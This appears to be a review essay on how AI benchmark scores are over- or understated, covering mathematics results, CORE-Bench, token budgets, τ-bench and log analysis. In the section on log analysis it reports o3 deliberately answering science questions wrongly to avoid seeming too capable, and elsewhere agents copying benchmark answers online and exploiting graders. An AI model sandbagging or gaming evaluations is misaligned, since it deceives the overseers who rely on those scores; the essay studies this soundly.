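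Requiring proofs in Lean also held scores down. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the proof about unit distances takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof relied on. The same post, dated 1 September, concluded that AI breakthroughs in mathematics were "real but still fairly uncommon."

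Five weeks later, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a mass release of results from an internal model, covering 372 open problems according to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026). One paper proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. By 29 October, 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures had been solved, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) attributes many of these solutions to OpenAI's release. By then, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* had added a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some computing problems are.

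Epoch AI's description held for individual problems. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and the model made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of those, or about 6% of the total. Leech and colleagues also note that by 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which they consider normal for research at this level. OpenAI got so many results because it could try thousands of problems, using an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing per result.

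In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical use for any of the results, but expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. A year earlier, people were disputing whether a model had solved any problem at all. Bloom's correction was accurate, and OpenAI's staff could have avoided the error by asking him what "open" meant. Readers who treated the correction as a forecast were mistaken, since it described what one model had done in one week of October 2025.

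### CORE-Bench: 42%, 78%, 95%

The CORE-Bench score was too low because of the test. The benchmark gives an agent the code and data behind a published paper in computer science, social science or medicine. The agent has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The benchmark's creators also run the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which uses standard scaffolds to keep comparisons fair.

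In late November 2025, HAL reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench with CORE-Agent, HAL's standard scaffold, nine points below the older Opus 4.1. The following week, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the HAL team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Anthropic's Claude Code. The team spent three days checking his results and published *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* on 3 December. Before any change to the grading, the two scaffolds compared as follows:

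| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | almost 10 points lower |

The HAL team was not sure why the scaffold mattered so much. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The table doesn't show which is right, but that tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4, which was not a 4.5 model, gained 14 points in Claude Code. Either way, a shared scaffold had made the comparison less fair, which was also OpenAI's complaint about ARC-AGI-3.

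The rise from 78% to 95% came from the grader. The benchmark's creators had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, the range in which a fourth run should fall. For three runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the usual formula is

accepted range = m ± 4.97s

This works well when results vary a little from run to run. If all three runs give exactly the same number, s is zero and the grader accepts only that number, so an agent whose computer rounds the last digit differently fails. Other tasks had vague questions, and the grader rejected answers based on valid readings of them. The team checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand on eight tasks with such faults and marked them all correct. It removed a ninth task, which was impossible because the paper's data were no longer online.

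After these changes Opus 4.5 failed only two tasks. In one it could not get the software packages to work together, and in the other it picked out the wrong results. Two failures gave a score of 95%, so the test had about 40 tasks. On a test that size, a score of 42% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so chance can't explain the 36-point rise from the scaffold alone.

This review could only raise the score, as was true of Browser Use's recheck of its WebVoyager runs. The risk of inflation is smaller here, because an agent is unlikely to arrive at a paper's exact figures by accident. The correction benefited Anthropic, which makes both the model and the scaffold, but the people who checked it ran the benchmark and had published the lower score.

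As with SWE-bench Verified, CORE-Bench's faults became visible only once agents were strong. When its creators built the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and few got far enough to give a correct answer in an unexpected form. The creators estimate that automatic grading was adequate for scores up to about 80% and that grading beyond that required people.

CORE-Bench was declared solved because agents had so little left to improve on, and the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now carries a note saying so. The score also passed 80%, the threshold at which the creators had planned to open a second test set made from different papers. "Solved" applies only to the benchmark, not to reproducing research in general. The creators had left out any paper whose code took 45 minutes or more to run, and they asked agents to reproduce a few specific results instead of the whole paper.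 They expected both choices to make the test easier than real work.

### What a larger budget reveals

Even with a good scaffold and a correct grader, a score can be too low if the agent runs out of tokens before it finishes. In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that larger token budgets raised success rates on its cybersecurity tasks and that newer models made better use of the extra tokens. In July, AISI's *More compute, more capability* extended the finding to software, mathematics and academic questions.

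In the main experiment of *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three generations of Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, which is ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When a run grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the older part with a summary. An agent could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. In half of the runs, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right.

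Raising the token limit from one million to ten million improved results on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least ten million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. An attack on a simulated network called The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a limit below 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped earlier would have concluded that the models could not do it.

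A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are the ones that best distinguish a new model from an old one. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent of 0.7 to 1.0, so a task that takes a person 20 times as long needs about 8 to 20 times as many tokens.

The token limit also affects estimates of progress. For the best models, the 80% time horizon on AISI's cybersecurity tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the previous year, the time horizon grew about 60% faster at the larger budget. AISI had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months at 2.5 million tokens. Growth 60% faster than that would shorten the doubling time to about 2.9 months.

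These results do not mean that the highest score is the most accurate. More tokens did not help on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where every model's score leveled off within its usual token budget. Newer models did worse than older ones on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark. An agent that is told after every attempt whether it was right also gets help that most users can't give it. In a hacking exercise, the agent would know anyway, because it can see whether it got in. On a benchmark with faulty tests, such as SWE-Bench Pro, repeated feedback might help the agent guess what a hidden test requires without doing better work.

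AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, the score is a lower limit on what the model can do. Scores at small budgets are also useful, since they show what people can get from the model with few resources.

### Bowman's case against underclaiming

Well before these cases, Samuel Bowman, one of GLUE's creators, argued in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) that researchers who wanted to resist hype often overcorrected and made AI systems seem weaker than they were.

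In one of Bowman's examples, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to reading tests. The best system they studied in 2017 scored an F1 of 39 on the altered paragraphs. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet, scored 69, which cut the error in half. Yet papers kept citing the 2017 result as if it described "current" systems. Bowman also looked at ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, a model from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of similar design, scored 96%. A reader surveying this literature would have been comparing new systems' successes with failures found in older ones.

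Bowman thought that understating what AI systems can do causes two kinds of harm. A company that sees a system working well has little reason to trust researchers who insist that it doesn't, and may then ignore their accurate warnings about bias. People who underestimate current systems will also prepare too late for more powerful ones. The Erdős problems fit the second part of his argument. If someone decided in October 2025 that AI could only search the mathematical literature, the unit distance result contradicted them about seven months later.

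One can reply that a company that exaggerates can win customers and investors, while the harm falls on people who rely on a system that isn't ready. Someone who is too skeptical usually has less to gain and may lose only some time. Bowman accepts part of this, writing that hype is probably worst in company publicity and the press, and that it can encourage reckless use of systems in settings where they do serious harm.

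The reply is persuasive for a buyer choosing a product, who can wait a few months and test the next version. It is much weaker for a safety test, where an underestimate can favor the developer rather than skeptics. If an evaluator stops an agent too early and concludes that it can't carry out a cyberattack, the developer benefits from a low risk rating and can release the model with fewer safeguards. The public bears the risk and may have had no say in the test.

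Underestimates may also last longer. Bowman points out that developers deliberately carry each model's successes over to the next and try to eliminate its failures, so a reported failure is more likely to become outdated than a reported success. He therefore proposes a rule only for reports of failure, which should state which model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

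## Audits across many agent benchmarks

Most of the cases so far became well known because the error was large or the company was famous, so they can't show how common such errors are. Several groups have since examined many benchmarks at once and found faults in most of them. The faults made some scores too high and others too low, by anything from a point or two to almost the whole score. Some of the largest figures describe how much an agent could gain by exploiting the faults, rather than what real agents did.

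### Ten benchmarks and a checklist

Zhu and colleagues, who defined task validity and outcome validity, built their checklist in 2025 after studying 17 agent benchmarks that leading developers used or that had won conference awards. The checklist has 43 items, according to *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the work. The items include checks that agents can reach the reference answers, that each task starts in a clean environment and that the grader accepts a right answer in different words.

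The researchers applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena and OSWorld. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in the reporting of results. Eight were published with no mention of weaknesses in their design.

These were popular benchmarks with public code, not a random sample, and one flaw in a few tasks was enough to count against a benchmark. The totals show that capable teams often overlook faults, but they don't measure how wrong the scores were. Zhu and colleagues measured that separately for several of the benchmarks.

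### An agent that does nothing

τ-bench (tau-bench), from the company Sierra, tests customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records in a database and changes them where the company's written policy allows. The grader then compares the database with the expected result.

In the airline part of the benchmark, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer may ask to change a non-refundable ticket, and a good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that sends only empty replies also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes all of these tasks and scores 38%. An agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

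GPT-4o could still be more useful than an agent that does nothing, and an agent that understands the policy and refuses politely deserves its pass. But because GPT-4o scored below 38%, it must have failed some tasks that it could have passed by doing nothing, presumably by making changes that the policy forbids. The overall score also doesn't show which kind of task an agent passed. An agent could score 50% by refusing every impossible request and completing fewer than one in five of the others. Reporting the two kinds of task separately would easily solve this. The problem is much smaller in the retail part of τ-bench, where only 6% of tasks are impossible.

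### Errors in real agents' scores

KernelBench, which Sakana used to test its AI CUDA Engineer, runs each kernel (a GPU program) on random numbers but never varies the size of the arrays or their layout in memory, so a kernel can pass even if it would fail on other sizes. Zhu and colleagues re-examined Sakana's kernels and found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points. A company that always runs one network at one size could still use a kernel that works only at that size, but a general software library could not.

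The errors on WebArena were smaller. Mistakes by its model judge, together with loose text matching, raised scores by 1.4 to 5.2 points. In one task, an agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes", and WebArena marked this correct although the right answer was 63 minutes.

OSWorld, by contrast, underestimated agents. Changes to websites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks that use the Chrome browser. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the leading open-source agent, by 28 percentage points. But 13 is 28% of 46, so the estimate is right only if the agent would have solved all 13 tasks on working websites. The figure is better treated as an upper limit, and the effect on the score for the whole benchmark was smaller.

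The 38% score on τ-bench differs because it comes from an agent with no practical use. Similarly, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, without doing any of the jobs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the University of California, Berkeley, reported near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, achieved without solving a single task. The audit shows that the graders can be exploited, but it doesn't show that any leading agent got its score this way.

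### Repairing CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench tests whether agents can exploit real security holes in web applications. Its builders, several of whom also worked on the checklist, used the checklist to revise it. In *CVE-Bench v2.0*, Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe a trial run in which an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model by then, was repeatedly scored as succeeding at one of the more complicated attacks. They became suspicious and found that the agent was passing without carrying out the attack.

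Fixing that fault changed three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10 points. On nine tasks, the grader had counted an attack as successful if there was a sign that the agent was attempting it. After the builders required proof that the attack worked, agents' success rates fell by up to 32.5 points.

The old scores made agents look more dangerous than they were. An evaluator who relied on them might have asked for safeguards that a model did not yet need. That is a less serious mistake than missing a real danger, but it can make people distrust later warnings.

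### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), describes 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The Princeton team could not compare agents on equal terms from published scores, because only two of the benchmarks had results for four or more of the nine models in the same scaffold. Unexpectedly, giving a model more reasoning effort did not improve its score in 21 of 36 comparisons.

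The team also used language models to search the logs, and people checked a sample of the models' findings. On AssistantBench, a set of questions that require web research, the team found eight cases in which the agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. In flight-booking tasks, some agents paid with the wrong credit card. A pass-or-fail grader gives zero both to an agent that makes this mistake and to one that gives up, although the difference would matter a lot to a customer.

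The test setups also had problems. In roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent ran into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. These obstacles may not have caused every failure, but they make the failures weaker evidence about the model. One scaffold in τ-bench's official code included examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they threw out the results.

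HAL later found that its software had counted some model responses twice on *Online Mind2Web*. According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on HAL's page for the benchmark, the error exactly doubled the reported costs and token counts for the affected models, but the other models' figures are correct. HAL had not yet recalculated the affected figures.

Accuracy scores are unaffected, but cost comparisons are now uncertain. Kapoor and colleagues had reported that running Online Mind2Web cost $171 with GPT-5 in the SeeAct scaffold and $1,577 with Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, a ninefold difference for almost the same accuracy. The true difference is less than fivefold if only the larger figure was double-counted, and about eighteenfold if only the smaller one was. Claude was more expensive in either case, but where the reported costs were closer, the ranking could be reversed. The team has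 stopped adding new models while it works on measuring how reliable agents are.

### Errors in both directions

In May 2026, several of the same researchers and colleagues from other organizations argued in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that nobody should trust an agent's score without examining the agent's logs (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes errors that evaluators had found this way. Some made agents look too good, such as when agents copied answers from the web or from a project's saved history.

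Many other problems made agents look too weak. A scoring fault in HCAST, a set of software tasks from METR, lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. The research lab Transluce raised scores on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages that the scaffold lacked. AISI found that models had refused some of its cybersecurity tasks and the grader had counted the refusals as lack of ability. In tests by Apollo Research, o3 sometimes gave wrong answers to science questions on purpose, after reasoning that doing too well could count against it.

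Kirgis and colleagues then studied the airline part of τ-bench in detail, using runs of 13 models that included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They judged 25 of its 50 tasks faulty. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy, for example by cancelling a booking that did not qualify for cancellation, so an agent that followed the policy failed. Another eight had ambiguous instructions, and the remaining eight had errors in the database or the grading.

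The score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all five tries. Across the 13 models, it averaged 20.8% on all 50 tasks and 40.0% on the 25 sound ones, so the models succeeded in all five tries on the faulty tasks less than 2% of the time. The benchmark was therefore failing agents that did the right thing, as well as giving credit for doing nothing.

The doubling may be overstated, because the researchers started from tasks that nearly every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises the average even if some of them are merely hard. But they also checked each task by hand, and a team at Amazon separately flagged 24 tasks, including 20 of the same ones. If only those 20 are faulty, and the models did as badly on the other five the researchers flagged as on those 20, the average on the remaining 30 tasks would be about 34%, still far above 20.8%.

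Language models could do part of this checking. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the faulty ones. An evaluator who deleted everything GPT-5 flagged would have thrown out 12 sound tasks. The models are useful for deciding which tasks people should look at first.

Reading the logs also uncovered a weakness that was not visible in the scores. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly on the sound tasks, but in the 13 of those tasks where the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules, GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. Thirteen tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but an airline choosing between the two models would still want to know about the difference, because real customers will also press for exceptions.

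### Ties created by pass-or-fail scoring

A benchmark can mislead even when its tasks are sound. When several agents tie, readers may conclude that the agents are equally good or that the tasks have become too easy. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, released in November 2026, traces many of these ties to pass-or-fail scoring, which records only whether each run passed and not how far it exceeded the passing mark.

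SWE-bench Verified scores contain too little information to rank the top agents reliably. The top ten are within 3.6 points of each other, and neighbors in the ranking are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Stricter tests from another research group rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing fixes, an error many times larger than those gaps. After correcting for this error, only five agents could not be distinguished from the leader, down from 23. The correction also reversed the order of eight of 18 neighboring pairs, but deleting the same share of passes at random reversed about as many. Better tests can therefore show which agents belong near the top, but not how to order agents with scores this close.

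ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which there is no perfect answer and the best solution wins, shows the effect of the passing mark. Its official score separates the top ten of 145 models into three groups. When the researchers rescored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the passing mark, all ten were tied. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs beat the median human, but pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure by how much.

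The usual response is a harder test. With the contest winner's result as the passing mark, the newest models separated again, but 89% of the older ones scored zero on every contest, so the test could no longer rank those. The researchers propose graded credit instead. A run that fails the basic correctness check scores zero, and any other run scores

s = log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. J is the quantity the task measures, J_base is its value for a simple starting solution, and J_ref is its value for a strong human or expert solution.

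Suppose a slow database query takes 8 seconds and an expert's version takes 2. An agent that cuts the time to 4 seconds has halved it once, while the expert halved it twice, so the agent scores 0.5. An agent that reaches 2 seconds scores 1, and one that reaches 1 second scores 1.5. If the passing mark were 2 seconds, a pass-or-fail test would fail the 4-second version and treat the other two as equal. The maximum score of 3 prevents one very high result from dominating the average, as Sakana's largest speed-ups did.

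On ALE-Bench this formula restored the three groups. The researchers' own runs on Terminal-Bench also showed large differences between models on single tasks. On a portfolio-optimization task, every run by three leading models passed, but Claude Opus 5's programs had a median speed-up of 10.9 times, compared with about 1.3 times for the other two models. The evidence that grading improves the overall ranking on Terminal-Bench is weaker. Graded scores separated four of the six pairs of models, while pass-or-fail scores separated three, and the extra pair was no longer distinct when only passing runs were compared.

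Graded credit also requires tasks with a quantity to measure. About a fifth of Terminal-Bench 2.0's tasks have a suitable one, but the researchers found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 30 from OSWorld. Even where graded credit applies, it doesn't always help. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass-or-fail scoring separated the top ten into four groups, while graded credit separated them into only three.

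### Right once and right every time

An average can also hide whether a system is dependable. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues on 24 November 2026, tests this with 544 questions that most people find easy, written in groups of four close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

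The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all the variants in a group, the same five averaged 85.8%. Some of that drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will get four independent answers in a row right about 89% of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

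Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the top score, 92.4%, went to a chatbot from one of Google's rivals, so there is little reason to suspect that Google designed the test to favor its own models. The article opens with the example of a chatbot that sometimes gets an arithmetic question wrong when asked it a hundred times. This example may mislead readers about where models fail, since 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

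The test also can't show how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd. Bowman and Dahl's objection to benchmarks built from current systems' mistakes applies here. The test uses single questions rather than agent tasks, and the researchers left out tools and scaffolds so that the results would depend only on the model.

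A test of consistency, such as the five-out-of-five score on τ-bench, needs a very accurate grader. If the grader wrongly rejects 5% of correct work at random, an agent that never makes a mistake will pass all five attempts on only 77% of tasks.

### What each remedy would have caught

The proposed remedies differ greatly in cost, and each would have missed some of the errors in earlier cases.

| Remedy | Would have caught | Would have missed | Cost |
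|---|---|---|---|
| Running a trivial agent first | The 38% for doing nothing on τ-bench, and the WebVoyager tasks that a search could solve | Tests that reject correct work | Almost nothing |
| A checklist and trial runs | CVE-Bench's lenient grading | Faults that only stronger agents expose, as on CORE-Bench | Experts' time |
| Reading the logs | Correct answers that CORE-Bench rejected | Sakana's faulty kernels, which the log would have shown passing | Model fees and checks by people |
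| A shared scaffold | Launch tables that mix different setups | The low score that HAL's own scaffold gave Claude Opus 4.5 | About $40,000 for HAL's runs |
| Graded credit | Ties at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Faulty tests on SWE-bench Verified | About $115 for 156 runs |
| Repeated runs | Agents that succeed only some of the time | Answers that a model has memorized | One more full run for each repeat |

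Running a trivial agent gives the most benefit for the effort, and there seems to be little reason to publish a benchmark without doing so. A checklist also takes little work compared with building the benchmark, but it can't anticipate every problem. Repeated runs are affordable only on some benchmarks. One evaluation costs an average of $13 on HAL's cheapest benchmark and more than $450 on Online Mind2Web, according to HAL's figures, which may be too high.

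Reading logs catches the widest range of errors, but it has also drawn the most objections. Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a well-built benchmark needs it, because builders can't foresee every route an agent will take. They also answer the objection that only the outcome matters, so an agent that finds a shortcut has still succeeded. This is sometimes fair, as when an agent in a hacking exercise breaks in by an unexpected route. But it is a poor defense of an agent that found the benchmark's answers online, because a customer's own problem has no published answers.

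The last objection is that model judges also make mistakes and that reading very long logs is expensive. The τ-bench results support the first point, since both models flagged many sound tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one specific behavior in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely reveals more than paying for extra runs. Their reply seems right for finding faults but is less convincing for estimating how common a fault is, which takes a larger sample and more checking by people.

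They also want developers to release logs with their scores, and someone to keep a public list of each benchmark's known faults. Such a list would take little work, and users of τ-bench would have learned from it about the faults that two teams documented separately. Releasing logs is harder, because logs can expose private data or leak benchmark answers into future training data. HAL encrypts the logs it publishes, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators controlled access.

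None of these measures makes an old score comparable with a new one after a benchmark changes. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* examined 57 model cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model, and found that only a third of the agent results could be compared with those for the same company's previous flagship. The researchers suggest running a few of the same agents on both versions of a benchmark to link the two scales. They tested this on ALE-Bench, treating half of the contests as the old version and a harder half as the new one. With three agents as the link, accuracy was within one to three points of what rerunning every old model would have achieved.
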